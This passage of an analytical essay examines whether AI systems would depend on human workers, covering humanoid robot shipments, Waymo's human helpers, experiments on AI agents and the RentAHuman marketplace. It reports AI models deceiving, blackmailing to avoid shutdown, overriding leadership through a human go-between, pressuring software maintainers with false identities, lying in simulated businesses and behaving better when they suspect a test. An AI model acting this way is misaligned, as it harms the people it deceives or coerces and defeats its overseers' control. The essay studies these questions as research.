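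Responding to people who think some tasks will resist automation, Binder supposes that people still have to do one task in every 20. The workers who used to do the other 19 can move to the remaining one, so output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. He expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then.

A 20-fold increase takes about 4.3 doublings. If the first takes four years, the second two and the rest one each, the increase takes a little over eight years. AI would depend on people throughout that time, and by the end nearly the whole labour force would be doing the remaining twentieth of the tasks. So growth can be rapid for a while even though AI still needs people. The argument assumes that an office worker in Ohio can take over the job at the mine in Chile. If people can't retrain or move so easily, the shortage would come sooner, and those already doing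 the essential jobs would have more leverage.

### Robot production in 2026

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number is rising rapidly. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Makers shipped another 16,000 or more in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). That brought the total for the first three quarters to over 38,000.

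Other counts of humanoid robot shipments vary widely. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026, including more than 19,000 from China (Gasgoo, *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1*, 2026). A Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). The two may define humanoid robots differently. But all the counts show production growing fast, and some forecasters have underestimated it. Morgan Stanley expected China to sell around 28,000 in all of 2026 (Fortune, June 2026). On IDC's figures, China had shipped two thirds of that number by the end of June.

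Counterpoint projects more than 50,000 shipments for 2026, about three times the number in 2025. IDC (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 a year by 2030, which would mean growth of about 79% a year from Counterpoint's 2026 figure. The following table shows when total production would reach 100 million robots, the lower of the two numbers Lee mentioned, if makers shipped 50,000 in 2026 and each growth rate continued.

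| Growth in yearly shipments | Year in which the total passes 100 million |
|---|---|
| Tripling, as in 2026 | 2033 |
| Doubling | 2036 |
| 79%, in line with IDC's forecast | 2038 |

Doubling every year would produce enough robots just in time for Cotra's ten-year forecast. But few products keep doubling for a decade, and the table includes robots that have already worn out or can't do much. Cotra recognised the problem of robots' limited abilities in the debate. Extrapolating from production would be reasonable if today's humanoids were as capable as people, but she and Lee don't agree that the relevant trend has started.

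The robots' current uses support Lee's view. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of the robots in Counterpoint's total went to entertainment, performances, research and producing training data. Another 19% greeted or served customers. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, a combined total of about 4,000 robots worldwide. Both industrial shares were rising, but most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places.

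Thousands of robots do no useful work today but record how to do physical tasks. Developers use the recordings as training data to improve the software that Cotra considers the main obstacle. If she is right, these robots could help make later ones useful.

Price no longer seems to be the main difficulty. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. His technical write-up puts current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, presumably because he is referring to more capable machines. But even a $200,000 robot would pay for itself in about nine months if it did the work of a person paid $30 an hour, day and night. Companies have put only a few thousand into factories, which suggests that the robots can't yet do this. Shipment figures don't show whether the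 reason is poor software, clumsy hands or constant repairs. A record of how many hours each robot works before somebody has to fix it would be much more useful for judging Lee's forecast.

### Waymo and the last one per cent

Lee expects most automation to come from specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job, with a company hiring someone for the rest, rather than from humanoids that do the whole job. Driverless taxis are the clearest example so far. He says the software of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, already handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

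Waymo's cars now work well enough for the company to expand quickly. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). In September, its cars completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

People still help Waymo's cars in ways that passengers rarely see. Stumpf notes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) that expansion requires more teleoperators, who assist cars from a distance. Waymo has also paid delivery workers to close car doors, according to news reports. A car can't set off again if a passenger leaves a door open and the car has no motor to shut it.

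Small tasks left to people, like this one, can add up to more work in total as automation spreads, even if people do a smaller share of the work on each ride. Suppose, for illustration, that one ride in a thousand ends with an open door. At September's rate of rides, that would be about 1,500 doors a month in California. If Waymo carried five times as many passengers and halved the rate of open doors, people would have to close about 3,800 a month.

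That wouldn't give them much power over Waymo. Almost anyone nearby can close a door, so one worker's refusal would delay the company by a few minutes. Teleoperators need training, but a company can recruit them over a much wider area because they don't have to be near the car. A strike by all of them at once would be more serious.

Waymo could end the door-closing job by using cars with powered doors. The teleoperators would be harder to replace, because they handle situations the software's designers didn't foresee.

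## Experiments on AI agents that need people and on people guided by AI

A company that needs a car door closed can offer someone a few dollars to do it. An AI agent could also lie to a passer-by or threaten him, but premise 4 implies that it would usually do better to pay. Since 2023, researchers have put AI models in situations where a person could help or obstruct them. Other experiments have tested whether people can do skilled work under a machine's guidance and whether they will follow a machine's instructions.

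### The TaskRabbit worker

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, a group called ARC Evals tested whether the model could gain resources and copy itself. During one test, GPT-4 hired a man through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. When he asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 told him it had a vision impairment. According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the researchers supplied the plan and carried out much of it, though people often retell the story as if the AI thought of hiring a human by itself.

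The researchers told GPT-4 in its prompt that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Its task was to hire someone to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a paid service that solves these puzzles. The researchers gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with a $250 balance. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page in text.

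GPT-4 wrote the advertisement, offered $20 and chose a worker, who soon opened the account. Logging in required solving another CAPTCHA, which GPT-4 decided to pass to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced that decision with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 sent him a screenshot, then returned to him when another CAPTCHA appeared, and this time he asked about robots. After he solved the last CAPTCHA, GPT-4 gave him five stars and a 10% tip. But the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the test rather than bother him again.

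GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, reasoning that it shouldn't reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. This is little evidence for or against premise 4, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, and it had no information it could have used to threaten the worker. But the episode does show why deception is awkward for the economic argument. GPT-4 paid the man and also lied to him, since he might not have helped if it had answered honestly, and it faced no penalty for lying.

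The researchers' assistance matters less today, because agents can now use a browser and post a job themselves.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

AI models often made threats in experiments that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published in 2025. A model managed the email of a fictional company and could send messages without anyone's approval. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a harsher version, the models could cancel an emergency alert and let the executive die.

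These rates are weaker evidence against premise 4 than they appear, because the agent had nothing to pay with and so the models were not choosing threats over payment. The threat also took little effort, since the researchers had put the man's secret in the agent's inbox. The agent had little more to lose because it already faced shutdown, and Salib and Goldstein think the law puts misaligned AIs in this position. The models did still choose to threaten him, since they could have argued their case or accepted the decision.

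Anthropic called the version with the emergency alert "extremely contrived". The models may also not have treated the office scenario as real. In Anthropic's original report, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in less than 7% of the runs in which it wrote that it was being tested. So a model may look safer than it is when it treats a scenario as a possible test.

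Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the blackmail mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations in which it had no tools. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the researchers gave it a different name.

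Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail scenario, only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a person facing a dilemma worked just as well with a small fraction of the data. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation.

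Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems, because Anthropic trained the model on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

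Even so, training greatly reduced the number of threats, although threats in the scenario had no greater downside than before. Premise 4 treats the choice between paying and forcing people as a matter of cost and leaves out how training affects an AI's inclinations. Depending on how well it was trained, an AI might refuse to threaten people even where threats would work, or might threaten them when paying would have served it better.

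### Persuading someone to act

Lynch and colleagues also studied newer models that could not themselves carry out tasks they were trying to get done. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, assisted a safety team at a fictional version of Anthropic. Atlas found evidence that the company was about to overstate how well a new model resisted misuse. It told its colleagues, then the team lead, and finally the company's leadership, who reviewed the concern and told it to stop. The company launched the model, the head of evaluations resigned, and the older test results disappeared. Atlas then tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It could read a channel shared with researchers at other companies but could not post there.

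Atlas considered who might act for it. In its reasoning, it described Jenny, a junior researcher, as scared but possibly willing. It sent her a link to the evidence, warned that the link might soon stop working and told her that outsiders were praising the false result. It also warned her that she could lose her job, and said it was not asking her to be a whistleblower. Jenny eventually asked for help wording an innocent-looking question. Atlas drafted one, and she posted it in the channel.

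Atlas persuaded Jenny to help without paying or threatening her. The evidence it gave her was genuine within the story, and her own conscience helped. The economic argument leaves out persuasion, though people have long used it to get others to act. People who share an AI's cause, or think they do, may help it without being paid. A misaligned AI could describe a bad cause in the same terms Atlas used for its good one.

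This makes Cotra's concern that a few willing defectors might be enough for a takeover seem more realistic. One willing person in a million would be very hard to find by advertising, but an assistant that talked to everyone in a company every day would have a much better idea of whom to approach.

It is unclear how often models would do this. The researchers had no reliable way to count cases of coaching, so they counted a cruder act, the model itself sending confidential material outside the company. In 20 runs of each of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did this three times, six models did it once each, and the other six never did. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary offices.

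Jenny was also an AI playing a part. Her instructions ruled out suggesting a leak, so the idea came from Atlas. A real employee with a career to lose might have said no or gone to her manager. A simulation like this can show that a model will look for a human go-between and what it will say to her, but not whether a real person would agree.

### Pressure on real people

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive real people during a cybersecurity challenge set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, and in 10 of these runs agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43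 runs, though most of the 17 were part of one long effort by a single agent.

That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, which required approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

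Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led it to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means, but it also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions. How the agent understood the situation is unclear. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent judged the website to be real but apparently concluded that the developers were part of the test.

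AISI cautions that it saw only a few such events, under very specific conditions, and cannot yet say how likely they are elsewhere. For example, the models' safeguards were switched off, and the public could not use the models that way.

Lynch and colleagues mention a similar case that happened outside a test. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

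Both agents needed permission rather than labour, which matters for premise 4. Paying someone forty dollars to carry a parcel is normal, but paying a maintainer that much to approve a piece of code is a bribe, which an honest maintainer would refuse and might report. Payment is therefore a much less obvious way to get the signatures and approvals in premise 1 than to get physical work done. An AI that can't bribe the person whose approval it needs has more reason to try lies and threats. But a maintainer also has far more leverage than one of thirty applicants for an errand, because few other people can give the approval.

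### Simulated businesses

In Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business and has money to spend. The original version, described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), gave the main agent a second AI to instruct for physical work. This helper stocked the machine, collected the cash and set the prices, standing in for a human or a robot. It earned no wages and could not resign, so the test can't show how an agent would treat its staff. Andon Labs has also put AI in charge of real shops with human workers, who earn wages and can resign.

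The benchmark is more informative about suppliers, customers and competitors. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model starts with $500 and tries to end a simulated year with as much money as possible. The table below shows five recent models' average results and how they behaved in this test or in a version where several models compete. The amounts and most of the descriptions come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and some details about Opus 5 come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

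| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, joined price cartels, broke agreements |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing |

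Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda, and its supplier refused to give it a discount. Opus 5.5 then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy should be to hide duplicate shipments.

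The models traded, but many of them cheated while doing so, as Thompson's model would predict for small thefts. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* also reports that Opus 5 slipped threats into its business emails, but it doesn't quote them or describe how suppliers responded.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance and never lied, which is encouraging. But it may just be better at business, and it might have earned even more by lying. It would be fairer to compare many runs of the same model with and without an instruction to be honest. Simulated suppliers may also be easier to fool than real ones, who can call each other and remember a customer for years. TechRepublic rightly cautions that the simulation doesn't prove that Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business.

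### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments let an agent choose between paying, asking, deceiving and threatening at known costs. *Thought Branches* (2025) comes fairly close. It classifies models' responses to the shutdown scenario as acceptance, professional appeal, deception, whistleblowing, veiled threats or explicit blackmail, but has no category for offering payment. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of businesses, many of which went bankrupt, and examined which tools, including illicit ones, the agents used to recover their losses. It tests how agents behave under financial pressure rather than how they treat the people they need.

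A direct test could give an agent a task that is worth $100 to it and that only a person can do. Suppose the person would accept $40, paid on completion, and would finish the job 95% of the time. By paying, the agent would gain an average of 0.95 × ($100 − $40), or $57. Suppose a simple request works 20% of the time, a lie 70% and a threat 80%, and the agent pays a $100 fine whenever it is caught lying or threatening. These numbers are invented, and an experimenter could set them at will.

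| Method | Average gain if caught 5% of the time | If caught 15% of the time | If caught 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | $57 | $57 | $57 |
| Asking | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Deceiving | $65 | $55 | $40 |
| Threatening | $75 | $65 | $50 |

An agent that cared only about money would threaten people when the chance of being caught was below 23% and pay them when it was higher. If it paid even when nobody could catch it, something other than cost, such as its training, would be stopping it from making threats. If it made threats when the chance was 30%, it would be wasting money, perhaps because it was acting out a story, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect Claude was. Researchers would also have to vary the fine and the price, and disguise the test as ordinary work.

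Researchers could also tell some agents that a robot would take over people's work after ten more tasks. The economic models imply that an agent would treat people worse as the handover approached, and this would be a fairly cheap way to check whether AI agents reason the same way.

Even a very good experiment of this kind would test only half of premise 4. It would show how an agent responds to given costs, but the premise is also about what the costs really are. Researchers would need real people to learn how often threats work compared with wages. No ethics committee would allow serious threats, but volunteers could agree beforehand to a game in which an AI might deceive them or take away a small bonus.

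### Novices guided by AI

Premise 6 assumes that people can do what an AI asks of them. They can obviously handle parcels, but skilled work is a harder test. Ultrasound is a good example because a scan depends on holding and moving the probe correctly.

In a trial published in *JAMA Cardiology*, Narang, Bae and colleagues (2021) had eight nurses who had never scanned a heart use an ultrasound machine with AI guidance. The software analysed the picture as it appeared and gave the nurse instructions for moving the probe. Each nurse scanned 30 patients, 240 in all. Heart specialists judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and 92.5% good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle. In a study of lung scans by Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues (2025), health workers who were not ultrasound experts scanned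 176 patients with AI guidance, and 98.3% of their examinations were of diagnostic quality.

These are strong results for beginners, although the nurses were used to handling patients and had some training with the system. The heart trial compared them with professional sonographers, but not with nurses working without the AI. It therefore shows that nurses and the AI work well together, but does not measure how much the AI's guidance helped.

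Novices had even less to do in a study of pregnancy scans in Zambia and the United States by Stringer and colleagues (2024). They swept a probe across the abdomen in a set pattern, and software estimated the age of the pregnancy. Across 400 women, the software's average error was 3.2 days in the main period the study examined, compared with 3.0 days for trained sonographers. The novices were close to being actuators in the engineering sense, since they supplied the movement and the software supplied nearly all the skill.

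AI guidance helped much less in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices for a randomised trial of biology work in the summer of 2025. Some could use AI chatbots as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In the chatbot group, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. Only four or five people in each group finished, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but even the largest gap, 69% against 55%, could be due to chance.

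Feedback is one likely reason for the contrast. The ultrasound software could detect the result of each movement almost immediately and correct the movement, whereas a novice in the laboratory had to notice that something was wrong, describe it and ask the right question. Laboratory work also involves many consecutive steps. Someone who gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

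The chatbots in this trial were much weaker than today's models, so its completion rates are probably out of date. An AI that watched through a head camera would also work more like the ultrasound software. Forethought assumes this arrangement when it estimates that AI direction could make manual workers twice as productive. The ultrasound trials make such a gain plausible for short tasks where a sensor can immediately detect whether the worker has succeeded. They are much weaker evidence about repairing a power station, where a mistake might not become apparent for a week.

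### Obedience to robots and AI

People who are able to follow instructions may not be willing to. Psychologists have studied obedience since the 1960s, when Stanley Milgram's experimenters told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, and many did. In more recent experiments, a robot has given the instructions, usually for a dull task rather than a cruel one.

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) asked 27 people to rename computer files by hand. When participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to go on. When the experimenter was a human, 86% were still working after 80 minutes, compared with 46% when it was a small humanoid robot. In a similar study by Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), 75% obeyed a human and 63% obeyed a robot. Robots thus seem to have less authority than people, but still enough to keep around half the participants doing pointless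 work.

People may obey a robot more readily in an emergency. Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot's directions instead of leaving the way they had come in, even though half had just seen it get lost.

People in such experiments may be deferring to the university rather than to the robot. They know that the university put the robot there, and they may assume that someone responsible has approved its requests. A person who takes a job from an AI agent might likewise assume that the marketplace or the company behind the account has approved the job. The AI could then benefit from the authority of institutions that don't know what it is doing.

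The refusals in the file experiments are also hard to apply to questions of control. The 54% of participants who stopped working for Cormier's robot did so because they were bored, and they had little to lose by leaving, whereas specialists working for an AI would have their income at stake. If the same share of specialists did refuse, they could easily block a task that needed four fifths of them.

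*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether advice from a language model affects people's honesty. Participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some first read advice to lie or advice to be honest, written either by a person or by GPT-J, an early language model. The AI's advice to lie made participants more dishonest, by about as much as the human advice did, whether or not they knew who or what had written it. Advice to be honest had no clear effect.

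GPT-J gave advice rather than orders, and it was far less persuasive than current models. The participants also stood to gain from lying, so the advice may have worked mainly by giving them an excuse. An AI that hired someone for a questionable task could give them both money and an excuse.

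## Records from a marketplace where AI agents can hire people

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. Its public listings record what agents and people ask for, what they pay and how many workers apply. The workers are real, unlike the simulated suppliers and colleagues in many of the experiments. But it is often impossible to tell from a listing whether an AI or a person is hiring.

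### How hiring works

Workers fill in a profile with their skills, location and hourly rate. People can post tasks through the website. Software can post them through an ordinary programming interface, open to any program with a valid key, or through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI models operate external tools. JURIST notes that an agent on the site usually works for the company or developer who connected it.

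Each listing gives a price per worker and a number of places, so one with 500 places at $1 each is an offer to hire 500 people.

The hirer pays into escrow, an account that holds the money until the job is finished, and releases the money after checking the worker's proof, such as a photograph. According to API Evangelist's directory entry *Rentahuman*, agents can pay by card or in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and their owners can control what they spend. On RentAHuman, customers can choose the worker themselves or let their agent choose.

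Escrow protects workers less than it seems to. Dallas Innovates' *‘RentAHuman’ Platform Includes North Texans Who Can Be Rented by AI Agents* reports that the platform holds the funds until the user or agent is satisfied, so the party that owes the money also judges the work. In March, an AI agent called Klawfman hired a content creator to free a lobster and film it. The agent announced that it had released his $270, but he complained that he had worked for two days without being paid. Futurism reports that the agent had human handlers, who said that they had sent the money and that the website might be at fault.

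### The listings in February

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, the independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar analyse the 303 listings public on 20 February. Excluding two joke listings priced at about a million dollars, pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25. Ninety-nine listings (32.7%) came from software rather than the website. This share was highest just after launch and later fell to 24.3%.

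Posting through software doesn't prove that an AI decided to post. A person can write a short program to do it, or tell an agent exactly what to advertise. Mehta and Deshkumar did find signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings under three names, typically 28 seconds apart. Some listings told workers to send their results to an address that only works on the poster's own computer, which suggests nobody checked them before they went out.

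Even a listing that an agent wrote by itself may serve an ordinary human purpose. Mehta and Deshkumar describe an agent's listing, apparently not reviewed by a human, for someone to deliver an item to a man in Barcelona at an exact time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* quotes what is evidently the same listing at greater length. The item was a cold Pepsi for "my human David".

Workers almost certainly filled only 295 of the 12,049 places offered in the 303 listings, or 2.4%, and one of the study's tables puts the share at 0.8%. The study describes the 295 as listings that were at least partly filled, which would be 97.4% of all listings. But 168 listings were still open and 50 had been cancelled, which leaves only 85.

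The study also gives two totals for applications, 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in a table. The smaller number is the sum of the figures for the three ways of posting. Workers greatly outnumbered jobs on either total. If workers filled 295 places, there were about 170 applications for each place on the first total and about 100 on the second.

Press reports probably also confused listings with places. RentAHuman's homepage advertised 12,049 "bounties" on the day of the snapshot, exactly the number of places in the 303 listings. A few days earlier, WIRED had reported that AI agents had posted 11,367 bounties, a figure that Dallas Innovates repeated. Most of these were probably places rather than separate tasks, and people rather than software had posted most of the listings.

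### The listings in May

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited a larger set of 981 records, collected on 31 May. All but one came from RentAHuman. Two similar marketplaces had only four open listings between them in August. YeckehZaare removed promotional posts, offers of services and records with no task, which left 779 listings. Two people read each listing independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

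| | February snapshot | May audit |
|---|---|---|
| Listings studied | 303 | 779 |
| Sign of software or an agent | 99 posted through software (32.7%) | 72 labelled as from an agent or bot (9.2%) |
| Labelled as from a human | 300 (99.0%) | 676 (86.8%) |
| Already cancelled | 50 (16.5%) | 404 (51.9%) |
| Physical work | 8.3% closed to remote workers | 48.5% involved physical action |

Two of the rows compare different things. The May figure of 9.2% comes from labels, whereas the February figure of 32.7% comes from how listings reached the site, so the drop doesn't show that agents lost interest. The figures for physical work differ partly because a "remote" task may still involve physical work. For example, taking a photograph counts as remote if it can be done in any town, but the worker still has to go outside.

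Even in May, about half the listings required no physical action. Many people on the site were therefore writing, testing software or promoting something online, rather than doing the physical work for AI systems that the economic argument depends on.

The high number of cancellations is hard to interpret. A hirer may cancel because nobody suitable applied, the plan changed, or somebody did the job without the site recording it. YeckehZaare treats cancelled listings as evidence of what hirers asked for, not as failed or rejected work.

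The audit was mainly about what workers must reveal to prove they did a job. About 37% of listings asked for a photograph and 31% for proof of identity, while 19% asked for work, evidence or availability on several occasions. Any hirer who can't visit the site, whether an AI or a person in another country, needs some such evidence. On YeckehZaare's scale from 0 to 5, 58.3% of the listings with an agent or bot label scored 4 or 5, compared with 55.9% of those with a human label. There is no clear sign, then, that agents demand more proof than people do.

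### Who is hiring

YeckehZaare also found that 75.0% of listings labelled as coming from agents or bots asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated monitoring, compared with 55.3% of those labelled as coming from humans. One would expect this difference if agents hired people mainly for things they couldn't do themselves.

However, YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data and presents it only as a hypothesis. The 72 agent or bot listings appeared under 20 names. One name accounted for half of the listings and also appeared on 13 listings with a human label. Thirty of the 72 were for research fieldwork, and all thirty involved at least one of the three requirements, compared with 24 of the other 42 (57%). Without fieldwork, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

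The labels are weak evidence of whether a person or an AI posted a listing. In February, the requester type was "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came from software. Either the user or the platform sets the label, and nobody outside the company can check it. A person might also enjoy posing as an AI, since the site's appeal depends on the idea of AIs hiring people. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a worker who stood in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying an AI had hired him. The artist Peter Weiler had offered $70 for the job because he wanted to try the platform.

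The best evidence about who posts the listings may come from Alexander Liteplo, RentAHuman's founder, who told Pérez Colomé in October that most came from humans who run or use agents. He bases this on how users identify themselves, so his claim has some of the same weaknesses as the labels. But his company became famous for letting AI hire people, so he has little reason to understate how often that happens.

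RentAHuman has also changed how it presents itself. In March, it told visitors to its homepage that AI needed their bodies, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026). By December, it was advertising people "for any task", including holding signs on busy corners, comparing designs and testing apps. It still offered to give customers' AI a body, but most of these services would suit a human customer just as well.

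### Plenty of workers and little demand

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within about two weeks of its launch, 776,000 sign-ups by July and more than 787,000 profiles in December. If these figures count roughly the same thing, growth had almost stopped by the summer.

Registering takes little effort and commits a worker to nothing. The lawyer who wrote the JURIST article signed up mostly out of curiosity. Even so, hundreds of thousands of registrations are decent evidence that many people have no objection in principle to taking a job from an AI. Lee doubted that society would tolerate AI directing people's work through cameras and earpieces. Short errands are much less intrusive than that, but these people registered without much persuasion.

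Registrations don't measure AI systems' demand for workers. Measuring that would require counting the paid, completed jobs in which an agent chose the task, which the public listings don't make possible. The company's early revenue was small. Liteplo claims in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile on the start-up investor's website, that it had 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user a month.

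Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried to earn money on the site soon after it opened. Wilkins recounts in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that Rogers first asked for $20 an hour, below the default rate of $50, and then for $5, but nobody contacted him. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, and heard nothing back.

An agent then accepted the journalist almost immediately for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic. The job turned out to be a publicity stunt for an AI start-up. When he didn't reply to a message, the agent sent him ten more within a day and began writing to his work email. Later, he agreed to put up flyers for 50 cents each and took a taxi to collect them, but they weren't ready. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that he made no money in two days and that every task was advertising for AI start-ups.

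One reporter's two days in the site's first weeks are weak evidence about the market, but they fit the February figures. They also show how little power an agent can have when it can offer only money. Once Rogers lost interest, the agent trying to arrange a delivery could only keep messaging him. He could ignore its ten messages because he had a job, but they might have worked on someone who needed the $110.

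Demand may be low because most agents do computer work for an owner who can run errands himself or use an ordinary delivery service. Owners may also not trust an agent to hire strangers with their money. The low demand doesn't refute the claim that a capable AI with goals of its own would need human help, because such an AI wouldn't have an owner willing to run its errands. But RentAHuman gives the claim little support, since it shows only that an agent can reach willing workers cheaply and that few agents have so far had much use for them.

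The surplus of workers matters more for control, because it makes one person's refusal easy to ignore.

### Abuse on the marketplace

Mehta and Deshkumar judged 51 of the 303 February listings, or about 17%, to be abusive. They describe six classes of abuse: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, getting around login checks and referral fraud. These classes cover only 35 listings, or 12%, and they don't explain where the other 16 belong.

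Some of the listings count as abuse only under a very broad definition. The largest class, reconnaissance, has 12 listings. Seven of them involved phone calls to a public library, in at least one case to confirm its opening hours. The researchers also put the Pepsi delivery in this class. They were reasonably worried that the same method could gather more sensitive information, but asking for a drink isn't itself abuse. The account fraud and impersonation listings were more clearly dishonest.

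It is not clear that AI makes the problem worse. Earlier research that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that around 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an older marketplace where people hired people, involved abuse of online services. The two studies may define abuse differently, but abuse was apparently at least as common there as on the marketplace where AI agents can hire.

Dishonest jobs also attracted many applicants. The one listing about getting around login checks drew 79 applications and one of the impersonation listings drew 72, compared with a median of 29 for all listings. Applicants don't necessarily go on to do the job, and some may not have understood the request. Still, these counts weaken the hope that individual workers will turn down harmful tasks.

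The marketplace itself could do more to screen listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that caught all 51 listings and wrongly flagged only one other. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because the researchers had already read the test listings when they wrote them. The rules also check each listing separately, so they would miss a harmful project whose parts all looked harmless.

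### Workers who do not know the purpose

A listing in Porto offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and record a video. Pérez Colomé reports that somebody did it, though the listing gave no reason. It may have been a joke, an art project or a way of collecting training data. In the TaskRabbit test, the man who solved CAPTCHAs for GPT-4 received a false reason for the request.

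In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, asks who would be guilty if such an errand turned out to be part of a crime. He works mainly with UK law and begins with three scenarios.

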